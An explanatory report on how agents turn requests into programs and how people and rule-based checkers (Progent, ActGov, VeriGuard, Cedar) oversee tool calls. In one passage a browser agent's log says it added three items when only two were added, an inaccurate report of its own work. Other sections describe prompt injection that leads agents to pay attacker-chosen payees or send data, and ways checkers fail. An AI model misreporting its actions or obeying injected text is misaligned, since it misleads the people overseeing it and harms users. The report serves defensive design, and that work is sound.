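A wrong query can also be marked correct by luck, because benchmarks usually compare its results with those of a reference query rather than comparing what the two queries mean. In Zhu and Choi's example, a query should average a customer's order totals but instead averages the prices of individual items. The two figures matched in the test database because each of the customer's orders contained one item. During training, Zhu and Choi used software to look for small databases on which a model's query and the reference query would give different results. The software found such a database for 32.8% of the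 queries that had earned a reward for returning the right result.

The audits also show that experts often pair a question with the wrong query, even though they can see the database and run the query as often as they like. BIRD's creators had two annotators work independently on each question and an expert review the result. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in one round of validation and 5% in the next, yet Jin and Zhu still found errors in most of the examples they checked. In November 2025, five doctoral students and a group of industry engineers released a revised version of BIRD, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample.

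Correcting the queries was also difficult. When Zhu and Choi had SQL experts repair 2,500 of BIRD's training examples, a second expert rejected 16.2% of the first round of corrections. People who write an agent's rules in a formal language do a similar kind of translation and can make similar mistakes.

Benchmark annotators often work on questions that someone else made up, and cannot find out what that person meant. An agent's user doesn't have this problem, so annotators' error rates are a poor estimate of how often users would misstate their own requests. The error rates are better evidence that a query can look right to a competent reader and still be wrong.

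### How well current models do

Corrected tests measure accuracy more fairly, and the best results on them are above 90%. Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on their 2,500 repaired examples and tested it on two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. It scored 93.8% on the version where the auditors had repaired both questions and queries, and 91.4% on the version where they had repaired only the queries and left unclear questions as they were. Generating 16 answers and choosing the most common result raised the scores to 94.2% and 93.0%. The strongest earlier open-source system, running on GPT-5.2, scored 5.6 to 8.4 points lower than the trained model's single answers.

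Zhu and Choi call this human-level because people scored 92.96% on BIRD. But those people took a separate, uncorrected BIRD test, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. With about 500 questions, a difference of one or two points could also be due to chance.

At 93.8% accuracy, roughly one request in 16 still produces the wrong result. That accuracy is a large improvement on the systems of 2021, and newer models may do better still, but at that rate a firm's agent handling 200 requests a month would get about 12 wrong. Grammar and type checks would catch few of these errors, since nearly all of the queries would presumably run.

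Some failures occurred because the model ignored definitions it was given. For example, it received a note defining "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but it wrote a query for values below 5. Ignored definitions accounted for 8 of the 33 failures Zhu and Choi examined before they changed the training to discourage this. An agent given the firm's own definition of "overdue" could likewise apply the more common one.

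### Requests with more than one reading

Some requests have several reasonable meanings, so better translation cannot settle every case. One BIRD question is which active school district has the highest average reading score. Zhou and colleagues point out that this could mean the average score of a single school or the average across a whole district. Each interpretation has a valid query, and the two queries can give different answers.

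Suppose a user tells an agent to pay Northgate Paper's March invoice. One open invoice, for 480 euros, is dated March and due in April. Another, for 310 euros, is dated February and due in March. Paying either would satisfy the firm's limits, so a checker that receives only the payment call can't determine whether the agent chose the invoice the user meant.

Showing the checker the request as well is not enough, because two users could type the same words and mean different invoices. The same call would then be right for one user and wrong for the other. Information about which invoice the user meant has to come from another source, such as the firm's handling of earlier invoices or the user's answer to a follow-up question.

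The system that Andreas and colleagues built prompts the user for missing information. If a user says "Create a meeting", the program stops because the meeting has no name, and the system requests one. This works well for missing details, but "the March invoice" leaves nothing missing from the payment call, so the program would not stop. Of the 100 mismatches that Andreas and colleagues examined, 23 involved requests with several possible interpretations.

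Models often fail to notice this kind of ambiguity. Saxer and colleagues wrote 80 questions that a cancer research database could not answer reliably and told a Llama 3.3 model to reject such questions. With the best instructions and examples, the model recognised nearly all the questions about information the database had no column for. It recognised only 30% of the questions that several columns could fit, such as one about "the score" for a gene in a database with more than one kind of score. For the rest, it usually picked one column and wrote a query. The test had only ten questions of each kind, and current models may do much better than the older one it used.

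Comparing several translations is more promising. Zhou and colleagues' error-detection system, SALUS, has four different models write a query for each question and looks for disagreement. It flagged all 14 ambiguous questions in its test set as faulty. An agent could do the same and ask the user whenever the programs would have different effects. The method is weaker when every model makes the same assumption. SALUS caught only 4 of 7 errors caused by inconsistent data, such as two tables with conflicting records of when users had written posts.

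Ambiguity is also common in practice. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were ambiguous or had another problem that prevented a reliable answer.

### From queries to actions

Database queries are harder to write than many of the calls an agent makes. In Eyal and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 87.7% on easy queries to 53.9% on the hardest. A payment call contains one operation and two values, so models should translate a clear request for a single payment more reliably than they translate an average benchmark question.

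But action programs often contain queries. To pay every supplier with an overdue invoice, an agent has to look up the suppliers and then loop through the list. Jin and Zhu found four Spider queries in which combining tables duplicated some rows. A duplicate row makes a total in a sales report too high, and it could make a payment program pay a supplier twice.

Trial and error is also safer when a program only reads data. Zhu and Choi's model can explore the database with several trial queries before answering, and a bad query wastes only time. An agent cannot try out a payment this way unless the bank offers a test mode, but it can run the lookup part of its program and inspect the list of suppliers before it pays anyone.

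Actions also have to be scored differently from queries. If a query returns the right rows, the user has what they wanted. A program that pays the right invoice might also delete the email the invoice came in, so a test of actions has to compare everything that changed. High scores on read-only queries show that models can usually find the right data, but they provide no evidence about unwanted side effects.

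SMCalFlow is closer to an agent's work because its programs change a calendar. It waits for the user's confirmation, which would also suit payments. Confirmation protects users only if they notice mistakes, but Eyal and colleagues found that, about 66% of the time, software engineers without SQL expertise misjudged whether a complex query matched its question.

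## Whether people can judge a program before it runs

To test whether people notice mistakes in a program, researchers usually show them a mix of correct and incorrect programs and report how many they judged correctly. That total can be misleading, because someone who approves every program still judges all the correct ones correctly. The share of incorrect programs that people catch is a better measure of oversight.

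### Reading the code

Eyal and colleagues asked four software engineers, each with more than five years' experience but no expertise in SQL, to judge about 20 complex queries written by a model. Half the queries matched the question and half did not. Each engineer saw half of them in SQL and half in QPL (Query Plan Language), which the researchers designed to break a query into small numbered steps. One question in their data asks for the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix. In plain words, its QPL steps are:

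1. Find the country whose head of state is Beatrix.
2. List the languages of every country and whether each is official.
3. Keep only the official languages from step 2.
4. Match the results of steps 1 and 3 by country code.

The engineers judged 34% of the SQL queries correctly and 67% of the QPL ones, where guessing would score 50%. Nearly all the improvement came from correct queries, of which they recognised 25% in SQL and 79% in QPL. The share of wrong queries they caught rose only from 50% to 53%. These figures are rough because four people made only about 40 judgements per language, and the overall difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The steps seem to have led the engineers to reject fewer correct queries, but there is little sign that they helped to catch wrong ones.

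People also miss errors in a language they know. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants were told that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 such errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

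The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. All participants reviewed finished code and could run it on their own examples. Someone approving a payment program usually cannot test it this way first.

### Explaining a program to someone who cannot read it

Most users need some kind of explanation. Berant, Deutch and colleagues explained queries in two ways in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018). Fixed grammar rules put each query into words, such as "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece" for a question about when Greece last held the Olympics. Highlighting marked the table cells that the query used. The 35 participants, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, Mechanical Turk, answered 20 questions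 each. For each question, they saw seven candidate queries and either picked one that matched or answered that none did.

Participants were right 78.4% of the time. A correct query was among the seven in 392 of the 700 cases, and participants chose correctly in 312 of those. That implies they correctly answered "none" in about 237 of the other 308 cases, or 77%, and picked a wrong query in the remaining 71. In a separate comparison, highlighting did not change accuracy but cut the average time for 20 questions from 24.7 minutes to 16.2.

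Seeing several explained queries side by side may have made them easier to judge, because the differences show a reader what to look for. The answer alone would not have been enough. When one question asked for the last year a team played in a particular football league, two candidate queries both returned 2004. One found the latest year listed for that league, while the other found the earliest year with the highest entry in a column about a different competition.

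Longer explanations don't necessarily help people judge a program. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, tested 97 students with no programming background. Each judged 30 answers from a text-to-SQL model, 17 of which were right. One group saw only the model's confidence score. Another also saw which words in the question had most influenced the model, and a third also got a step-by-step account of the query in plain English. The students judged 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by approving every answer. They caught 48% of the wrong answers. The group with the fullest explanation caught 45%, slightly fewer than the others.

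Step-by-step explanations worked better when people could inspect and edit the steps. In *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), a user can click on any step to see the rows it produces, and can rewrite a step in ordinary language to make the model correct the query. Thirty people tried the tool, half of whom had never used SQL. The model's first query was correct in 48% of the tasks, and participants ended with a correct query in 85% of the tasks they completed.

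Two older tools running on the same model reached 67% and 56%. The better one also explained queries step by step, but its users could make only limited corrections from menus. When Tian and colleagues removed the highlighting and the intermediate rows in a follow-up with eight people, accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%, so most of the benefit probably came from the editable steps. Even with the full tool, participants in the main study accepted a wrong query in 15% of the tasks they completed.

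### How a paraphrase can hide an error

A paraphrase check requires much less of the user, who reads one sentence and answers yes or no. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) tested this in *Did You Mean...?* on SMCalFlow, the collection of calendar requests. They chose 100 programs in which their model had low confidence (below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1). A second model turned each program back into a sentence, and three people decided by majority vote whether the sentence matched the user's request.

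| Policy | Programs run | Wrong programs run | Right programs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Run only programs above a confidence threshold of 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run a program if people accept its paraphrase | 68 | 37 | 31 |
| Translate the accepted paraphrase into a new program and run that | 68 | 28 | 40 |

The researchers picked uncertain programs, which is why 67 of the 100 were wrong. The threshold blocks 51 of the wrong programs, but it also blocks 17 of the 33 right ones. People using the paraphrase check rejected only two of the right programs, but they caught just 30 of the wrong ones (45%). That may be acceptable for calendar reminders. For payments the threshold is safer, though half of the programs it lets run are still wrong.

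People missed so many errors partly because the paraphrases resembled what a user would typically say. The second model had learned to write them from programs paired with sentences that users had typed. Users leave out details, and two programs may differ only in those details.

The request to pay Northgate Paper's March invoice could produce a program that pays the invoice dated March or one that pays the invoice due in March. A model of this kind could describe both as "Pay Northgate Paper's March invoice", and the user would approve either one after reading their own words back. Fixed rules like those of Berant and colleagues would have to name the column the program checks, so the user could see which date it uses.

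Even with an accurate paraphrase, the reader has to notice small differences in wording. In a second experiment, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme let people choose from a list of up to ten paraphrases. In the 93 cases where people picked one, their choices corrected five wrong programs and replaced four right ones with wrong ones. Many of the wrong choices involved options that looked like rewordings of each other but came from different programs.

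The result in the last row of the table is better because a paraphrase has fewer typos and oddities than the original request, so it is easier to translate. But the program that then runs is new, and nobody has checked it. A firm that used this method for payments would need another check.

### Choosing between outputs

People can also judge a program by what it does with a small example. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called APEL that works this way. One task is to list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query returns every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. Even an expert can miss the mistake. But in a table where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, the query returns "Alice", and anyone can see that no student in the table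 owns both.

APEL finds such an example automatically:

1. The language model Codex writes many queries for the question. Software groups the queries that behave alike and keeps the 16 most common groups. Each group's starting probability depends on how often Codex produced it.
2. The software generates many large random databases and keeps the one that would best separate the candidates.
3. It removes 5% of the records at random, over and over, and favours removals that leave the database as informative as before. From the versions with at most 30 records, it takes the most informative.
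4. The user sees this small database with up to six different outputs and picks the correct one, or "none of the above".
5. The software updates the probabilities and, if it is still unsure, asks again, up to three times in all.

To measure how informative a database is, APEL uses entropy. If p(s) is the current probability that query s is right, the remaining uncertainty is H(p) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). The expected gain from asking about database i is

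IG(i) = H(p) − E[H(p′)]

where p′ is the distribution after the user's answer and E averages over the answers the user might give. Two equally likely queries have an entropy of 1 bit. If they return different outputs and the user never errs, the answer removes the whole bit. If they return the same output, the answer removes nothing.

Users do err, so the software doesn't discard a query after one unfavourable answer. It applies Bayes' rule, with r for the user's answer and s(i) for the output of query s on the database:

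p′(s) ∝ p(s) × P(r | s(i))

While collecting answers, the system modeled each user as picking the correct output with probability 0.7 and otherwise answering at random. One wrong answer therefore lowered the right query's estimated probability without ruling it out.

The researchers recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. The students worked through 240 questions from the Spider benchmark, looking at databases of about eight records on average. Their individual answers were right 72% of the time. Combining their answers gave the correct query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. Spider's expert annotators also scored 75%, though they had no candidate queries to help them. Two of the researchers had set the correct answers using APEL, the method being tested, which may have favoured it. Codex's candidates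 included a correct query for 88% of the questions, so the students could not have scored higher than that.

This approach is attractive for agents because the user judges an outcome. In the Northgate case, the two readings give different results on the firm's real invoices, so the agent can ask whether to pay 480 euros or 310. Other differences need an invented example. If one program pays invoices below 500 euros and another also pays those of exactly 500, a made-up invoice for 500 euros will tell them apart. The software would have to run both programs with payments switched off and compare the calls they attempt. This comparison can't reveal a mistake that every candidate program shares.

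### Watching a screen agent

Screen agents have an advantage here because they work in windows that users already know, while tool calls often run out of sight. Users can also check an agent's account of its work against the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a technology firm using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it order food. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. Another participant learned that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affected a ticket price, only because they happened to be watching.

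The screen sometimes gives a good preview of what a click will do. Just before the last click in the invoice example, a confirmation page that the bank built for its customers shows the payee and the sum in a familiar layout, which makes the click easy to judge. Many buttons have no such page, so someone who sees the pointer over "OK" in a settings window has to know the application well to foresee what will change.

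A task can also take many clicks, and a user who watches all 31 steps of setting up a Salesforce territory saves little time over doing the work themselves. Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but most of the 12 found the record of its actions long and repetitive. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual passes to an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of those participants noticed.

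Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three summaries of finished runs, again with 12 people. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different tasks, but the participants' comments suggest a reason for it. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable, while a list of assumptions draws attention to what the agent took for granted.

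The researchers built a new interface around that list and tested it with another 12 participants, who found errors faster. But their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

Some users prefer to limit what an agent can reach. The 2025 study *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* describes one user of web-browsing agents who keeps the agent away from sensitive business documents and another who runs it on a separate device.

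### Approval fatigue

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that existing systems very rarely asked users to confirm an action before the agent took it. Coding agents are the main exception, and they provide the largest body of evidence on what happens when an agent asks often.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are weak evidence of how well users judge commands, since most commands are harmless.

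Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published this result while promoting the automated check that replaces the approval requests. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, and people may take more care with their own work. Still, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests turned off. Most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was written out for them, so showing an action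 as text doesn't ensure that people will read it.

People can become attentive again for a while after an agent fails. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an error that the tests exposed. They caught 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, but users interviewed for the same study also described checking less after an agent had done well. If this pattern holds, people may supervise better agents less carefully, and those agents' rarer mistakes may be harder to catch.

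Users seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic reports that they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to run single actions. A plan describes the whole task and usually comes before the work starts, when changing course is easy. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how many faulty plans they accepted.

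*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on users' accounts of failed tasks, recommends showing users the agent's plan before it starts. While the agent works, the interface would alert them to departures from their request instead of asking them to approve every action. But the evidence for plan review is mixed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

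A plan also leaves out decisions that come up later. For example, someone who approved a plan to compare aquarium prices would not have learned from it that the agent would estimate one of the prices. Adding every contingency makes the plan too long to read. The plans of Foerster and colleagues' screen agents, for instance, averaged 213 lines.

### What to show before an action runs

In most of the studies, people missed about half of the errors or more. The studies used different tasks and different people, so their results are only roughly comparable.

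| Study | What people judged | Share of errors they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Eyal and colleagues | Complex SQL queries | 50% |
| Eyal and colleagues | The same kind of query as numbered steps | 53% |
| Rai and colleagues | Answers with an explanation | 48% |
| Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme | Paraphrases of uncertain programs | 45% |
| Berant and colleagues | Seven explained queries, all wrong | About 77% |
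| Dissanayake and colleagues | Python code that passed its tests | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers with a list of requirements and assumptions | 65% |
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands among routine requests | 14% |

The evidence is strongest for concrete examples, which let people with no training match experts' accuracy and exposed mistakes the experts had made. Breaking a program into steps helps people recognise correct programs, but it helps with wrong ones mainly when people can inspect and change the steps. A free-form paraphrase is the weakest aid, since it can repeat the request's ambiguity.

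A summary of effects has less direct evidence behind it, but it avoids that weakness if software produces it from the program's own calls. Before paying Northgate Paper, the firm's software could run the program with payments held back and show the user this:

```
Pay Northgate Paper        480.00 euros
Invoice                    dated March, due April
Paid earlier today           0.00 euros
Assumption                 "March invoice" means dated March
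```

The software can fill in the first three lines from the attempted call and the firm's records. The last line has to come from the agent, which may fail to identify its assumptions. The invoice or the day's total could also change between the preview and the payment, so the software should compare the real call with the approved one and stop if they differ.

A user can read four lines like these for one unusual payment, but probably not for 200 payments a month. The firm would do better to have software enforce its limits on routine payments and to show the preview only for new payees, large sums and ambiguous requests.

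## Checking each tool call against written rules

In the simplest automated check, software compares each call the agent proposes with a set of rules and passes it to the tool only if the rules allow it. The most basic version doesn't use a language model to decide, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result.

### A rule for paying invoices

The firm's limit on single payments and its list of saved payees fit into one rule:

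```
allow pay(payee, amount)
    when payee in saved_payees
     and amount > 0
     and amount <= 500
```

The software applies the rule by substituting the call's values for payee and amount, then checking whether all three conditions hold.

| Proposed call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| pay("Northgate Paper", 480.00) | All three conditions hold | Allow |
| pay("Northgate Paper", 48000.00) | The amount is over 500 | Refuse |
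| pay("Northgate Papers", 480.00) | The payee is not on the list | Refuse |
| delete_payee("Northgate Paper") | No rule mentions this tool | Refuse |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for agents that refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it. If the checker allowed calls by default, the agent could use each newly installed tool until somebody wrote a rule for it. Rules can also forbid calls, and the checker applies those rules first, so an allow rule cannot override a ban. Each rule also specifies whether, after a refusal, the software stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent tries something else.

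### Keeping a history

The rule above considers one call at a time, so it would allow three separate payments of 480 euros on one day, even though together they break the firm's daily limit of 1,000 euros. The checker needs a running total and a fourth condition:

```
     and paid_today + amount <= 1000
```

| Payment of 480 euros | Paid earlier today | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
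| First | 0 | 480 | Allow |
| Second | 480 | 960 | Allow |
| Third | 960 | 1,440 | Refuse |

If the agent sends the second and third calls at the same moment, both checks may read a total of 480 and both payments may pass. The software therefore has to check the total and add the new amount in one uninterrupted step. It also has to keep one total for the whole account, because a separate total for each task would restart at zero every time the agent treated an invoice as a new task.

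Some dangers build up gradually, and a fixed limit can react to them too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that acts at the ten-minute mark leaves the robot no time to return. The paper's monitor uses past runs to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to an unsafe one, and intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as usual. An estimate is less suitable for the spending limit, which the firm can enforce exactly by adding up what the agent spends.

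### Searching the rules for gaps

A person can check a rule with four conditions by eye, but a larger rule set may allow a combination of circumstances that its author never considered. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for such gaps before the agent starts work.

ActGov turns each proposed call and its context into a record, a fixed list of values, each with only a few possible settings. One value shows whether the task permits this tool, and another shows whether the action sends data out. Each argument also has a value for its origin, such as the user's request, a trusted document, injected text or "unknown". Software computes many of the values directly from the state of the system. A language model fills in some that require reading, including an argument's origin, by choosing from the permitted settings. The rest combine other values with "and", "or"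 and "not".

A language model then proposes rules about these values, using descriptions of the tools and examples of attacks and harmless tasks. Some rules limit each task to the tools and resources it needs. Others apply to every task, such as a ban on sending data to a recipient taken from injected text. A few require an extra step, such as the user's approval, when the agent should not decide alone.

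Next comes Z3, a widely used SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. For each safety condition A, Z3 tries to satisfy this formula:

∃ r, v . Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

A solution is a record r of permitted settings for which the rules P give a verdict v that breaks the safety condition. If one exists, Z3 returns it as a counterexample and the language model revises the rules. Once Z3 has proved that no solution exists for any safety condition and an administrator has confirmed the rules, ActGov freezes them.

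A reduced version of the invoice case shows how the search works. Suppose each record has three values:

- the payee's origin, which is the user, the firm's own records, outside text or unknown;
- whether the payment is within the 500-euro limit;
- whether the day's total is within the 1,000-euro limit.

There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible records. The proposed rules block a payment if it breaks either limit or if the payee came from outside text, and allow everything else. The safety condition is that every allowed payment is within both limits and goes to a payee from the user or the firm's records.

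Twelve of the 16 records break at least one limit, so the rules refuse them. Of the remaining four, the rules refuse the one whose payee came from outside text and allow the other three, including a payment to a payee of unknown origin. That payment breaks the safety condition, so Z3 would return it. The model could then change the rule to allow only payees from the user or the firm's records. The revised rules would allow two records, both of which satisfy the condition, so the next search would find no violations.

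A person could do this search on paper, but 20 yes-or-no values already have about a million combinations, and ActGov computes 23 values from the state of the system alone. The search always ends because each value has a limited number of settings. While the agent works, ActGov fills in the record for each call and applies the frozen rules without needing the solver.

The search takes the values as given, so it treats "the day's total is within the limit" as a yes or a no and does not test the code that adds up the payments. ActGov's published list has a value for whether an earlier bank transfer was allowed but none for a running total, so the firm would have to write the code for that total itself.

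### How ActGov performed

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two collections of tasks in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack messages and office work. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which the agent must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones. GPT-5.5 proposed the rules over ten rounds, and people reviewed them. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

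| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed: no defence | ActGov | Progent | Attacks succeeding: no defence | ActGov | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 71.4% | 65.3% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 51.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 81.6% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
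| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 21.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

On AgentDyn, between 10 and 31 of about 280 attacks succeeded against undefended agents, and only one or two succeeded against agents with ActGov. The main drawback was that agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, the completion rate fell by 12 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models. Firms bear this loss even when no one attacks their agents, so ActGov is more worthwhile for agents that read a lot of untrusted material.

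The comparison with Progent gives ActGov an advantage because ActGov's rules came from practice on half of the same benchmark, whereas Progent writes new rules for each task. Zhang and colleagues also split the benchmarks by task-attack pair, so the same task could appear in both halves with different attacks.

Their further tests show how much the practice mattered. When they used the AgentDojo rules on AgentDyn, DeepSeek's task completion fell from 60% to 10%. When they used the AgentDyn rules on AgentDojo, it fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either case, mainly because the rules blocked most of what the agent tried to do. With rules that a model wrote from less practice material and without human review, agents completed 28% to 53% of AgentDyn tasks, depending on the model. A firm would therefore need examples of its own work before it could expect results like those in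 the table.

### Checking changes, code and whole policies

Progent uses a solver to control how rules change during a task. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have altered. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ are a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

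Z3 decides whether this holds. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and treats any other change as an expansion, which requires approval.

For example, the first rules for paying a Northgate invoice might allow payments to any saved payee up to 500 euros. After the agent reads the invoice, an update could narrow them to 480 euros for Northgate Paper. If a deceptive line in the invoice leads the model to add permission to send emails, Z3 classifies the update as an expansion and Progent holds it back. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

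With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every expansion was approved automatically. The first rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded much more often in these tests than in ActGov's, so the two papers' reductions are not directly comparable.

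A solver can also check the code that enforces a rule. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rule as a Python function, along with conditions the function must meet. A precondition must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition must hold when it finishes. For the invoice rule, the precondition might be that the amount is positive, and the postcondition that the function returns "allow" only if the payment is within both limits.

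The model first asks the user about anything ambiguous in the request. The system then tests the function on examples and passes it to Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, which tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post}

The verifier tries to prove that if the preconditions hold when the function p starts, p will finish and the postconditions will hold. If the proof fails, the model uses the verifier's error message to revise the function or its conditions. The finished function then checks each action while the agent works.

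No attack in Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks on agents, succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four models. Miculicich and colleagues also tested a simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action without writing a rule. It stopped every attack too, but it interfered more with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 40% of their tasks under the simpler guard and 63% under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The proof therefore prevented no further attacks on this benchmark, but it does give assurance about inputs that nobody tested.

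Companies already use similar rules to control what people and programs may do in ordinary software. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, work with Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon Web Services. With amounts in cents, the firm's rule could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
    resource.isSavedPayee &&
    context.amount > 0 &&
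    context.amount <= 50000 &&
    context.paidToday + context.amount <= 100000
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here the agent, and the resource is the payee. The context holds other facts that the application supplies, including the day's total. Cedar denies a request unless a permit rule matches it, and a matching forbid rule overrides every permit. A schema declares which attributes exist, and Cedar's validator rejects rules that refer to anything else.

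Cedar also has a compiler that translates rule sets into formulas for an SMT solver. The solver can decide whether one rule set allows only requests that another allows, or whether the two allow exactly the same requests. If the firm reorganises its payment rules, it can prove that the new version allows no payment that the old one blocked, or get an example of a payment that only the new version allows.

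Shi and colleagues consider existing authorisation languages unsuited to agents because an agent's needs change as it works. Those changing needs are a good reason to add rules for each task, but they have little bearing on a spending limit that stays the same across tasks. Their own system, Progent, lets an organisation set fixed rules that no task-specific rule can override.

### When the facts are wrong

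A rule gives the right verdict only if the facts it uses are right. In eight of ActGov's 19 published rules, at least one of the main values depends partly or wholly on how a language model reads text. One of these rules blocks arguments that came from injected text. If the model labels a payee from a malicious email as part of the user's task, the rule does not block the payment. The verdict is still deterministic, because the same record would produce it every time.

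Zhang and colleagues reply that the language model only picks from a short list of settings and never decides whether to allow the action. This restricts an attacker, who must produce a particular wrong label and also satisfy every other rule. But a single wrong label can still turn a refusal into permission, and Z3 cannot detect the error because it checks what the rules do with each record, not whether the record is true.

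VeriGuard depends more heavily on such readings, because a language model extracts the values that the verified function receives. An example in the model's instructions shows what can go wrong. The example text is a request to email two people, one identified by an email address and the other only by name, but the sample answer contains an address for both. A function that checked those recipients would be checking an address that isn't in the text.

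The firm can avoid much of this problem in its payment rule. The payee and the amount are already arguments of the call, so ordinary code can look up the saved payees and add up the day's payments. The firm needs a language model when a rule concerns meaning, such as whether a payment serves the user's intended purpose. To check where a value came from, software can sometimes track it through the program instead, as the next section explains.

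### When the rules are wrong

A solver compares rules with safety conditions, but people or language models write both. If VeriGuard's model misreads "1,000 euros per day" as "1,000 euros per payment", it may make the same mistake in both the function and the postcondition, and the proof will then succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users confirming that the conditions match what they meant.

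Vatsa and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind in the vocabulary that rules use. A musician wants to let her band members download her new album. If the schema gives each user a role, such as "band member", the natural rule lets a member of any band download it. Safety conditions that use the same attribute would allow the same downloads, so comparing them with the rule wouldn't reveal the mistake. Somebody has to notice it when reviewing the schema.

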